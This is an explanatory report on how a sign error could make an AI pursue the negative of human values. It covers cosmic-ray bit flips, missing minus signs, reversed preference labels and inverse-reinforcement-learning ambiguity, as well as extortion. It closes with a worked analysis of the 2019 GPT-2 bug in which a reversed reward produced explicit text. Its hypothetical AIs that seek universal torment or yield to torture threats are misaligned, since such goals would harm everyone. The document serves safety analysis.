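# Sign flips and near misses: how an almost correct AI goal could lead to outcomes worse than death

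## What is a sign flip, and what could be worse than death?

In the study of AI risk, a sign flip is an error that makes an AI system pursue the exact negative of the goal its designers meant to give it. If the intended goal captured human values well, the flipped system would seek the outcomes people most want to avoid, some of which are plausibly worse than everyone dying. The danger depends on progress in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, because someone has to give an AI a good description of human values before an error can reverse it.

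### A goal and its negative

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent with a utility function takes the action with the highest average number, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. V stands for the utility function that would correctly express human values. Nobody has written V down, and humanity may not have a single coherent one. This report assumes that it does. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, acknowledges making the same assumption in an essay on his site Reducing Suffering.

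Multiplying every number V assigns to outcomes by 3, or adding 50 to each, doesn't change what the agent does. Multiplying them by −1 reverses its preferences. If V puts outcome A above outcome B, then −V puts B above A, and this holds for every pair. An agent that maximises −V therefore minimises V, with the same knowledge and planning skill it had before.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page last updated in December 2017, the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a cosmic ray striking a badly designed AI and reversing the sign in this way. Four invented outcomes show the effect. In one, the paperclip maximiser, the field's standard example of an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, turns everything within reach into paperclips, and everyone dies in the process.

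| Outcome | V | −V | Number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | +100 | −100 | a few |
| A universe of paperclips | 0 | 0 | the maximum |
| Quick extinction | 0 | 0 | a few |
| Universal torment | −10,000 | +10,000 | a few |
| **What the agent picks** | flourishing | torment | paperclips |

An agent with the unrelated goal kills everyone but gains nothing from tormenting them. The −V agent rejects two outcomes in which everyone is dead because another outcome satisfies its goal better.

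Replacing −10,000 with −1 would not change that choice, but the size of the number matters when people weigh a gamble. Suppose an AI project ends in flourishing with probability 1 − p and in torment with probability p. It beats certain extinction only if 100(1 − p) − 10,000p is above zero, which means p must be below 1 in 101. Tripling every number in the table would not change that threshold. The numbers are made up, so the threshold is only illustrative, but it shows how a small chance of a flip can make an otherwise attractive gamble worse than extinction.

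### A floor under V

Now suppose we floor V at death's value by changing every negative value to 0, so torment goes from −10,000 to 0. An agent with this floored V still picks flourishing. The negative of the floored V gives flourishing −100 and each of the other three outcomes 0, so the flipped agent avoids flourishing and has no preference among the rest.

Strictly, that leaves torment tied with extinction. But a tie gives the agent no reason to put effort into torment, and a little uncertainty makes extinction the better option. Torment needs living people, who might escape or have good experiences. Suppose the torment plan has a 1% chance of leading to something worth +10 before the flip. Its expected score for the flipped agent is then −0.1, compared with 0 for extinction or a universe of paperclips. The agent therefore chooses an outcome in which everyone is dead, which is a catastrophe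 but not worse than death.

Where zero falls on the scale doesn't affect which outcome scores highest under −V. If we add 10,000 to every value in the V column, the scores run from 0 to 10,100, but torment still scores highest under −V. A floor here therefore means that no outcome scores lower than death.

Moral theories differ on whether they have such a floor. Tomasik compares three kinds of utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total well-being. Classical utilitarianism counts happiness and suffering, while strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering. The worst outcome under both is the one with the most suffering, so flipping either gives the same result. "Positive utilitarianism", which would count only happiness, has a floor because its flipped goal is a universe without happiness, which an empty universe would satisfy.

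He also points out that the damage from a flip depends on how much worse the world could get, by the measure of the AI's original goal, than it would otherwise have been. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips, so flipping a paperclip maximiser into a minimiser would remove only a few. But Tomasik supposes, as a rough guess, that the future will by default hold a millionth of the suffering it could hold, so a flipped suffering minimiser could make things far worse. For the same reason, a V that includes more of what matters can have a lower minimum. If people persuade others that insects matter and the AI's goal reflects this, a flipped AI has a reason to create tormented insects as well as tormented people.

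A floor also has a drawback. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that an AI that scores extinction and worse-than-extinction outcomes equally will not care which one it gets if forced to choose. On a smaller scale, the commenter adds, such an AI would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die, since there is always some chance that the person will enjoy life again. How much this matters depends on how often an AI would face such choices.

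A sign flip leads to something worse than death only if V ranks some outcomes below death and the AI can reach them. The first condition fails if the AI's goal is so narrow that it doesn't cover the things people dread, because −V then doesn't cover them either. Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard relies on this possibility. The second fails if V does cover such outcomes but the AI lacks the power to bring them about. An AI maximizing −V would then bring about the worst outcome within its reach.

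### Outcomes worse than death

A worse-than-death outcome is one that people would rank below the quick death of everyone. To support the idea that anything could rank that low, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) starts with individuals. It cites a 2016 survey by Rubin, Buehler and Halpern of hospital patients with severe illnesses. A majority rated each of several conditions as worse than death, including incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. These were judgments about imagined states, as Sotala and Gloor concede, and people are not always good at predicting how they would feel. They add that some people in such states do choose to die in countries with voluntary euthanasia. The conditions in the survey are very mild next to what a −V agent would pick, so the survey supports only the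 modest point that ranking a state below death is an ordinary human judgment.

Sotala and Gloor extend a chart by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that sorts risks by how many people they affect and how severe they are. One person's death is personal and "terminal", and human extinction is global and terminal. Bostrom's 2013 version had a further column for "hellish" severity but gave no concrete examples. Sotala and Gloor add prolonged torture followed by death for a single person, and a "global hellscape" for everyone.

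How bad a future must be to be worse than an empty one depends on one's values. Sotala and Gloor offer a deliberately crude calculus in which a mostly happy life counts +1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and never existing 0. By this count, a future is worse than an empty one if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would judge a future containing torture worse than an empty one even if most lives in it were happy. Universal torment is worse than an empty future on either view.

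Yudkowsky uses "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI whose outcome is worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips. A sign flip could cause such an outcome. So could extortion, since an enemy could threaten an AI that holds V with the worst outcome under V. A related term, "s-risk" (short for suffering risk), means the risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering in Earth's history so far.

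A −V agent that spread through the galaxies would bring about both, but one can occur without the other. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. In a civilisation of that size, a tiny unhappy minority could suffer more than all the creatures that have ever lived on Earth. That would count as an s-risk, but many people would prefer it to extinction if everyone else flourished. The reverse happens in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", whose title Yudkowsky uses as his label for this kind of catastrophe. A computer has killed all of humanity except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture. That is worse than a quick death for everyone, but with only five victims, the suffering is too small in scale to be an s-risk.

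S-risks also have a wider range of causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides them into incidental ones, which are side effects of pursuing some large goal; agential ones, in which a powerful being intends the harm; and natural ones, which need no agent. A sign flip doesn't fit neatly into one category, because the designers cause the harm by accident and the AI then pursues it on purpose.

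### Near misses and wide misses

A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gets the goal almost right but causes great harm because of the remaining error. A wide miss is an AI whose goal has nothing to do with human values, such as the paperclip maximiser. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, used "near misses" only for AIs whose builders knew the risks and tried to get things right. He distinguished these from AIs that nobody controls and AIs that faithfully carry out bad intentions, such as a wish to punish an outgroup. Sotala and Gloor describe much the same thing as a near miss using Bostrom's term, "flawed realization".

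In AI, a near miss is a narrow failure to get the goal right, and the harm does happen. The phrase means nearly the opposite in accident research, where it refers to an incident that hurt nobody but easily could have, like two aircraft passing too close.

Tomasik treats the sign flip as the prototype of a near miss and gives a real example. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email posing as one from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". By his own account, he had meant to type "illegitimate". The attackers got into the account. A correct reply would have prevented this, and Tomasik notes that pure gibberish would have too, so the nearly correct reply did more harm than a meaningless one would have.

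Writers on the subject often explain this in terms of design space, the set of possible AI designs, in which two designs are close if a small change turns one into the other. Yudkowsky compares a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 with one that gets −34. The two are close in design space even though their answers are far apart, and so are an AI that maximises V and one that maximises −V. Reversing the goal of a paperclip maximiser, however, only yields an AI that gets rid of paperclips. Yudkowsky expects most simple goals to be like this, and to lead to a universe that "merely kills us". Far fewer outcomes are hells, and an AI would have to be aiming at something close to one to produce it.

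### Where the idea came from

The worry that an almost correct AI goal could be especially dangerous is older than the terms "sign flip" and "near miss". *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, which a game developer posted on the forum LessWrong no later than May 2012, argued that nearly friendly AIs could be more dangerous than AIs built with no attempt at friendliness. One of its examples is an AI that loves mankind and decides to put it down like a sick old dog, but it doesn't discuss a reversed sign. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a participant wondered how many "worse-than-paperclipping AIs" lie around the friendly ones. Tomasik's essay refers readers to a 2014 explanation of near misses by David Althaus, and Gloor made them a separate category in June 2016. Yudkowsky's page, which explicitly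 pairs V and −V, reached its present form on 5 December 2017, though he may have begun it earlier, and Sotala and Gloor were citing it within a week. Tomasik's undated essay quotes the cosmic ray example from Yudkowsky's page, so at least that passage was written later.

### Two terms from the training of language models

The AI described so far is imaginary and has V written into it. Language models get their behaviour from training, where two components matter for sign flips. The first is a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to score an AI's outputs. Developers train the AI to earn high scores, so the reward model has a role similar to V's. The second is a KL penalty (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which penalises the AI for drifting from the text its original version would produce. This helps keep the output readable, because a model trained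 only for high scores may produce gibberish that the reward model rates well. The score and the penalty each have a sign in the training code, and in 2019 a bug at OpenAI reversed both signs at once while the company was training its language model GPT-2.

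## How could an AI end up pursuing the opposite of its intended goal?

An AI that pursues −V needs almost everything that an AI pursuing V needs: an accurate description of human values, a good understanding of the world and the ability to plan. Most faults in complicated machines make the whole machine worse rather than just reversing its goal, and a badly damaged AI is bad at bringing about anything, including torment. So we need to consider both what has to break and what has to keep working for each proposed route to −V. The routes below are hardware faults, programmers' sign errors, reversed training labels, wrong inferences about what people want, and extortion by another agent, which needs no error in the goal.

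### Hardware faults

The cosmic ray in Yudkowsky's thought experiment can reverse an AI's goal only if the AI stores the goal's sign in a single place. Computers store numbers as bits (0s and 1s), and in the usual format one bit records whether the number is positive or negative. Suppose the AI multiplies V by a stored number that is normally +1. If that number's sign bit changes and everything else keeps working, the AI maximises −V. On Arbital, Yudkowsky attributes this to "poor design permitting single-bit errors to have vast results".

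How often does one particular bit change? Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, counted memory errors on most of Google's servers between January 2006 and June 2008. Their figures are history by now, but they give a sense of scale. On average they found 25,000 to 75,000 errors per billion hours of operation per megabit. A year has 8,760 hours and a megabit is about a million bits, so the lower figure gives

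25,000 × 8,760 ÷ (10⁹ × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

errors per bit per year, and the higher one about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷. The chance that a particular bit flips is lower still, because a broken memory cell that fails a thousand times counts as a thousand errors.

The average also overstates the danger to a typical bit. Only about 8% of memory modules had any error in a given year, and the worst fifth of those produced over 94% of the errors. The median affected module had between 42 and 167 errors a year, depending on the type of machine. If we spread 100 errors over the 8.6 billion bits of a one-gigabyte module and multiply by the 8% chance that the module has any errors, a given bit has roughly a 1 in a billion chance of an error each year.

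That is the chance without error correction, but Google's servers had it. The common kind stores extra bits alongside the data so the machine can repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Each year, 0.22% of memory modules had errors that the machine couldn't repair. If each error involved two bits in a one-gigabyte module, a particular bit had about a 1 in 2 trillion chance per year of being affected. The machine would then have shut down.

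| Case | Yearly chance that one particular bit flips |
|---|---|
| No correction, average error rate | at most 1 in 5 million to 1 in 1.5 million |
| No correction, typical module | about 1 in a billion |
| With correction, error beyond repair | about 1 in 2 trillion, followed by a shutdown |

With a million copies of the AI running, the chance that at least one flips in a year would be about 1 in 1,000 in the middle row and 1 in 2 million in the last row. This supports Tomasik's suggestion on Reducing Suffering that error-correcting memory could deal with cosmic rays. Data from Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that most memory errors come from permanently damaged cells rather than passing radiation.

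A neural network, however, has no such bit. Each layer multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, so reversing one weight changes only one term in one of those sums. If a reward model's last step is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, a fault would have to reverse all 4,096 of those weights and leave the billions of others unchanged to make the model output the exact negative of its score, and random faults are not that selective.

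Some weights matter far more than others. Earlier researchers had found "super weights", individual weights that a language model cannot do without. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested this again by setting these weights to zero. In OLMo-1B, a small open model, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose 3,663-fold. Accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that still knew the answers and avoided them would score well below 25%, so the damage removed the model's ability to answer rather than reversing its choices. In the larger OLMo-7B, perplexity rose even more, but accuracy fell only from 73% to 60.5%. In five other models, removing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. The researchers didn't test what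 happens when a super weight's sign is reversed, but their results give no sign that any single weight determines whether a model pursues a goal or its opposite.

Error correction protects stored data, but chips can also miscalculate without any warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. It is fairly common in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and describes tests on 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. The researchers trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one, then compared the gradients, which are the directions in which training adjusts the weights. In the worst case, the error was 5.1% of the size of the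 correct gradient. An exact reversal would be an error of 200%, because a number and its negative differ by twice the number's size.

Over longer runs, the weights on faulty machines drifted away from the correct ones, although the models predicted text equally well. One model fine-tuned on a faulty machine scored zero on a multiple-choice reading test, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%. Ma and colleagues trace the zero to a sudden spike in the training error shortly before the end, which ruined the weights. The model had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, though a model that knew every answer and avoided it could also score zero.

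The sign bit is one of the less dangerous bits to flip. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits in the multiplications of a small language model during training, far more often than real hardware would. Each number had a sign bit, exponent bits that set its size and further bits that held its digits. Flipping the sign bit or the digit bits made no noticeable difference to how well the model learned, while flipping exponent bits raised its error or produced values that were no longer numbers. Exponent flips do more harm because they can make a number vastly larger. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.5.

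The effect of a hardware fault also depends on where it occurs. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in the calculation that determines which earlier words a model draws on had lasting effects on training. Such faults can spoil a model, but the experiments give no example of one that reversed a model's aims.

### Missing minus signs

The program that trains a neural network sets the sign of the goal in one place. Training software usually minimizes a number called the loss. To maximize a reward model's score, the programmer defines the loss as minus the score. Suppose the reward model gives a polite answer +2 and an insulting one −3. The correct losses are −2 and +3, so training pushes the network towards politeness. If the programmer forgets the minus sign, the losses are +2 and −3, and training pushes the network towards insults.

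A single wrong character in the code can cause a sign flip, and it takes no luck for the rest of the system to stay intact. The reward model still scores good answers above bad ones, and the software that adjusts the weights still works. The program doesn't crash either, because a reversed loss is still a valid function to minimise. This kind of error has already happened, in the GPT-2 bug.

A large program has many places where a sign error can go unnoticed. One component may output a penalty while another takes a reward as input, and a minus sign can be wrongly added or dropped wherever values pass between them. Two sign errors cancel out, so a programmer who fixes only one of them flips the goal of a system that had been working.

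Tomasik finds human sign errors "slightly more worrisome" than cosmic rays, and recalls college physics problems that he got right except for a minus sign. His example of the Podesta email, in which "legitimate" replaced "illegitimate", also shows how much else has to go right for a reversal to do harm. Delavan's reply told Podesta to change his password immediately, which was sensible advice if he went to Google's own site, but calling the email legitimate sent him to the attackers' link. The people who received the reply acted on it because it was clear and came from someone whose job was to know.

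Reducing Suffering lists ordinary engineering remedies: sanity checks, and separate teams that each write their own version of the utility function for comparison. A sign error is easy to spot if someone looks at what the system does before it becomes dangerous. For example, developers would quickly work out why a model insults everyone. The error is harder to catch if the system first acts on the reversed part of its goal after nobody can correct it any more.

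### Reversed labels

A programmer can get every sign right and still train on data that point the wrong way. To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers and record which answer in each pair they prefer. The usual model of these choices gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. If A scores 2 points more than B, people should prefer it about 88% of the time.

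Suppose somebody reverses every label in the set, perhaps because one program writes 1 for "the first answer is better" and another reads 1 as "the second answer is better". Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), the scores −r fit the reversed data exactly as well as r fitted the original data. Tests on held-out examples from the same file would look just as good, because their labels are reversed too. The developers would notice only if they tried the reward model on answers whose quality they already knew.

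Scattered mistakes behave differently. If p is the true share of people who prefer A and a fraction ε of the labels flips at random, the share who appear to prefer A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Random flips pull this share towards one half, but A stays ahead until more than half the labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of flipped labels on Pythia-1B, a small language model. The study used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and then measured how often the trained model ranked correctly labelled pairs the right way round. The table compares the results on one dataset, HH_Golden, with what the formula gives when 90% of people truly prefer A.

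| Share of labels flipped | Share who appear to prefer A | Accuracy after DPO, from Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 74% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 66% | 73.3% |
| 40% | 58% | 58.6% |
| 50% | 50% | not tested |
| 100% | 10% | not tested |

The match is only loose, because in the experiment the chance of a flip depended on features such as the length of the answers. But even with 40% of labels flipped, the model still ranked more than half of the pairs correctly. If the formula is a guide, flipping every label should lower accuracy to around 1%. Careless annotators therefore produce a weak signal, and an exact flip requires careful annotators and labels that are wrong almost every time.

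Moderate label noise can leave a model worse than it was before preference training, without reversing what it ranks highly. With 10% of labels flipped, the trained model still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its answers won only 34% of comparisons with the starting model's, according to an AI judge. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons at every noise level tested.

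A reversal can also affect only part of a dataset. If annotators misread the scale only on medical questions, most medical labels would be wrong, but most labels overall would be right, so the overall error rate would look harmless. A model that can tell the topics apart could then learn to prefer bad answers to medical questions and good answers to everything else. This seems more likely to happen by accident than reversing a whole dataset, though it would produce a partial flip rather than −V.

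Xu and colleagues propose estimating, for each pair, the probability that its label was flipped. At an estimate of 50% the pair has no effect on training, and above 50% the model is trained towards the opposite of the label. With 40% of the HH_Golden labels flipped, this kept accuracy at 98.8%. But if the estimates are bad, the method can also reverse correct labels, and the data alone cannot show which labels are wrong. For example, 82% of the labels would favour A if 90% of people preferred A and 10% of the labels were flipped, but also if only 10% of people preferred A and 90% of the labels were flipped. The proof that the method recovers people's true preferences assumes an accurate estimate of the flips.

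### Wrong inferences about what people want

The same ambiguity arises when an AI tries to learn human values by watching what people do. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, the AI works out which reward function, a rule that scores what happens, would explain their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI cannot identify the reward function from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

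"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and it includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would actually do in every situation.

For any planner p, define a planner −p that treats each reward as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

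(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Whenever a planner p with reward R fits a person's behavior, the planner −p with reward −R fits it too. The second explanation describes someone who wants the opposite and is just as skilled at acting against their own wants.

Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee. Let R assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, so −R assigns −1 to tea and 0 to coffee.

| | Ann's reward is R | Ann's reward is −R |
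|---|---|---|
| **Ann picks what she values more** | tea | coffee |
| **Ann picks what she values less** | coffee | tea |

Her choice rules out two of the four explanations and leaves two with opposite rewards. Both predict that she will choose tea tomorrow, so watching her again doesn't help. But an AI that acts on her behalf would bring her tea if it settled on R and coffee if it settled on −R. If the choice were instead between pulling her hand away from a hot stove and leaving it there, an AI with the wrong explanation would hold her hand in place. This route is dangerous because the AI would have flawless knowledge of how people behave, and would only have to be wrong in inferring what they want from that behaviour.

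Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. A standard measure of an explanation's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. But a program that produces p and R needs only a few extra instructions to produce −p and −R, and the same instructions turn them back again. The lengths of the two explanations can therefore differ only by about the code for two negations. Even this small difference doesn't reliably favour p and R, because which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. A language built around penalties instead of rewards could make −R shorter to write than R.

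Simplicity also favours explanations that nobody would accept, such as that Ann wants nothing and merely behaves as she does, or that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are close to the simplest explanations possible, and argue that any realistic account is longer because it must include details such as why some biases are stronger than others. An AI that relied on simplicity alone would therefore be more likely to settle on a useless goal than on −V. With no assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, but −R stands out because it is about as simple as the right answer and keeps all of that answer's detail.

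Existing methods assume that people tend to choose what they prefer. In a common version, the probability that Ann chooses tea is σ(b × d), where σ is the logistic function, d is how much more she values tea than coffee, and b measures how reliably she acts on her preferences. If she chooses tea 73% of the time, then b × d is about 1, which fits b = 1 and d = 1 as well as it fits b = −1 and d = −1. Assuming that b is positive rules out the second possibility, in which she prefers coffee.

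This is a very reasonable assumption, and people make it about each other all the time. But the sign of the inferred reward depends on it, and no amount of observation can establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They can hold in general but fail in particular cases. A smoker who wants to quit but keeps lighting up is acting against his preference, and an AI that assumes b is positive will conclude that he wants to go on smoking.

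Knowing that a person is rational isn't always enough to work out what they want. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a very strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and she calls his bet rather than folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the rare hand that beats hers. These two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is rational in both cases. To tell which reward she is pursuing, an observer also needs to know what she believes about Bob's hand.

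The theorem implies that an AI cannot discover the right sign by itself, however clever it is and however much data it has. This is no reason to expect that AIs will infer −V, because every practical method includes some assumption that sets the direction. For example, developers who collect preference labels assume that the chosen answer is the better one.

### Extortion

Extortion can lead to an outcome worse than death even if the AI has exactly the intended goal, V. As Yudkowsky points out on Arbital, the most effective threat against such an AI is to bring about the worst outcome according to V. For this to happen, another agent must have the power to cause that outcome and must expect that a threat might work.

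The invented values from the first section show why someone would threaten torment rather than extinction. Suppose the AI is on course for flourishing, worth +100, and another agent demands resources whose loss would reduce this to +50. The agent threatens universal torment, worth −10,000, if the AI refuses. If the probability that the agent would carry out the threat is q, refusing is worth 100(1 − q) − 10,000q on average, which is less than the +50 from giving in when q is above about 0.5%. If the agent threatened extinction instead, worth 0, refusing would be worse than giving in only if q were above 50%, a threshold about a hundred times higher.

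An AI with the floored V from the first section would treat the two threats alike because it scores torment no lower than death. A paperclip maximiser would ignore both unless they also meant fewer paperclips.

The harm comes when someone carries out a threat. The AI might refuse a demand because it misjudges how serious the other agent is, and the other agent might follow through so that its future threats are believed. Unlike a −V agent, an extortionist doesn't want suffering for its own sake and would rather the AI gave in. It gains nothing from threatening an AI that it knows will never give in, so Yudkowsky worries about an AI that holds V before its designers are sure it can resist extortion. One proposed defence is to give the AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra thing to care about, so that extortionists threaten that instead of what matters. Specifying V more accurately would not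 help here, because an extortionist could then learn more exactly what to threaten.

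## What happened when a real training run had its reward reversed?

In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward in a training run for its language model GPT-2. The model was supposed to learn to write cheerful prose, but while its developers slept, it learned to write only sexually explicit text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the bug in one paragraph near the end. Writers on AI risk have since cited it in arguments about how likely a sign flip is.

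### The overnight run

The team wanted to train a language model on human judgments instead of a rule written by programmers. They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained it further on a large collection of books. In the sentiment task, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and wrote 24 more. Workers hired through the company Scale AI saw the excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train GPT-2.

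With the signs right, this worked well. In one excerpt, three characters walk up to a senior constable at the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 continued with neutral dialogue, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them. After the model had trained on only 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

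The instructions also told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative", and not to choose it even if it was cheerful. The rule was sensible, and the reward model learned from it to give explicit text its lowest scores.

Then someone refactored the code, reorganising it without intending to change what it did, and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Training now pushed GPT-2 towards whatever the reward model scored lowest. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model soon wrote only explicit text, "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

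Both the paper and a shorter account, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a factory worker halt the assembly line, would have let any labeler stop the run. This implies that labelers were reading the output during training. The team did send them samples throughout training to measure the model's progress, and in some runs used the new labels to retrain the reward model 19 times. If the bug occurred in one of those runs, careful labeling may have made things worse, because each rejection of explicit text could have helped the reward model recognise it, giving the reversed training a more accurate target.

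It isn't clear when the bug occurred. The paper's account mentions "very low ratings", but in the published experiments labelers only picked the best of four continuations. An earlier version of the task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, so the bug may date from then.

### Why the output was not gibberish

The paper calls the bug remarkable because "the result was not gibberish but maximally bad output". To see why gibberish was the more natural thing to expect, we need the formula that the training program was maximising. Let ρ(y) be the probability that the original model writes a continuation y, π(y) the probability that the model in training writes it, and r(y) the reward model's score. The intended reward is

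R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. If training has made a continuation 100 times more likely than it was originally, log(π/ρ) is about 4.6, so with β = 0.5 the continuation loses 2.3 points. The penalty limits how far the model can drift from its original English to get a higher score.

Without the penalty, even a correct reward can ruin the text. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the best strategy is then to produce the single highest-scoring text every time, even if it is nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test, the model continued a love story with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

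Now suppose a bug reverses the whole of R. The training program then maximises

−r(y) + β log(π(y)/ρ(y)),

and what used to be a penalty for drifting away from natural language is now a reward for it. This explains the paper's remark that a reversed reward "would usually produce incoherent text". In this case, however, the KL penalty changed sign too. A second reversal of the penalty undoes the first, which leaves

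−r(y) − β log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

This formula rewards low scores and still penalises unnatural text, which is just what the model's behavior looked like.

This is a reconstruction from the paper's wording, since neither account includes the faulty lines of code. That wording only makes sense if "the reward" means the combined R. If it meant the score alone, there would be one minus sign on the score and one on the penalty, which gives the formula that rewards gibberish.

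The structure of the code makes this plausible. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which rebuilt the system from OpenAI's released code, describes how the program calculates a penalty for each token, then adds the reward model's score at the last one. The rest of the program receives only this sum as its reward. A stray minus sign after the addition would reverse both the penalty and the score, and a second one in the penalty calculation would restore the penalty's correct sign.

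The released code can't settle the matter because it trains models in the right direction. Hugging Face ran it and closely matched its results. The repository, OpenAI's *lm-human-preferences* (2019), also leaves out the part that generated the labels, and OpenAI tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

### Four continuations

We can work out what each version of the formula would produce. With the signs correct, the best possible model is

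π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this to get r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the intended reward:

R(y) = β log Z − β log(π(y)/π\*(y)).

The average of log(π/π\*) over the model's own output is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which measures how different they are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the average reward is highest when π equals π\*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a form of Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence, with the original model as the starting belief and the score as the evidence.

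If the score changes sign and nothing else does, the same argument gives a best model proportional to ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β). The starting belief ρ is unchanged, including all its knowledge of English, but the evidence now favors outputs with low scores.

If the whole of R changes sign, the average reward becomes β times the KL divergence from π\*, minus a constant. Training then pushes the model as far as possible from π\*, the model the developers wanted. It gets furthest away by always writing the continuation that π\* makes least likely.

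Suppose there are only four possible continuations, with invented probabilities and scores, and β = 0.5. The third and fourth columns of numbers show how often the best model would write each continuation. In the last column's case, the best model always writes the same continuation, so the numbers show the average reward for always writing each one.

| Continuation | ρ | r | Correct signs | Score reversed, penalty intact | Both reversed: reward for always writing it |
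|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 0.90 | 0 | 15% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Cheerful | 0.09 | +2 | **85%** | under 0.01% | −0.8 |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −4 | under 1 in a million | **97%** | 6.3 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | 0 | almost never | almost never | **13.8** |

With the correct signs, the cheerful continuation's 2 extra points multiply its odds against the ordinary one by e⁴, or about 55. It goes from a tenth as likely as the ordinary one to more than five times as likely. With the score reversed, the explicit continuation's −4 becomes +4, which multiplies its odds by e⁸, or about 3,000. It goes from 90 times less likely than the ordinary continuation to 33 times more likely. Gibberish scores 0 either way, so its odds against the ordinary continuation don't change.

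When both parts change sign, gibberish gets the higher total because it is so improbable to begin with. The explicit continuation gets 4 points for its score and 2.3 for being unusual, while gibberish gets 0 for its score and 13.8 for being unusual. The real gap would be far larger, because 24 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 would typically have a probability of around 10⁻¹¹³ or lower.

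The rule against explicit text strongly affected the outcome. If labelers had treated explicit text as no worse than ordinary text, its score in the example would be 0, and the model with the reversed score would write the ordinary continuation about 99% of the time. The real task also had gloomy continuations, so without the rule GPT-2 would probably have written miserable text instead of obscene text. This is a small example of the floor under V from the first section. The reversed model went as low as the scale allowed, and the developers had extended the scale downwards to keep the model from writing explicit text.

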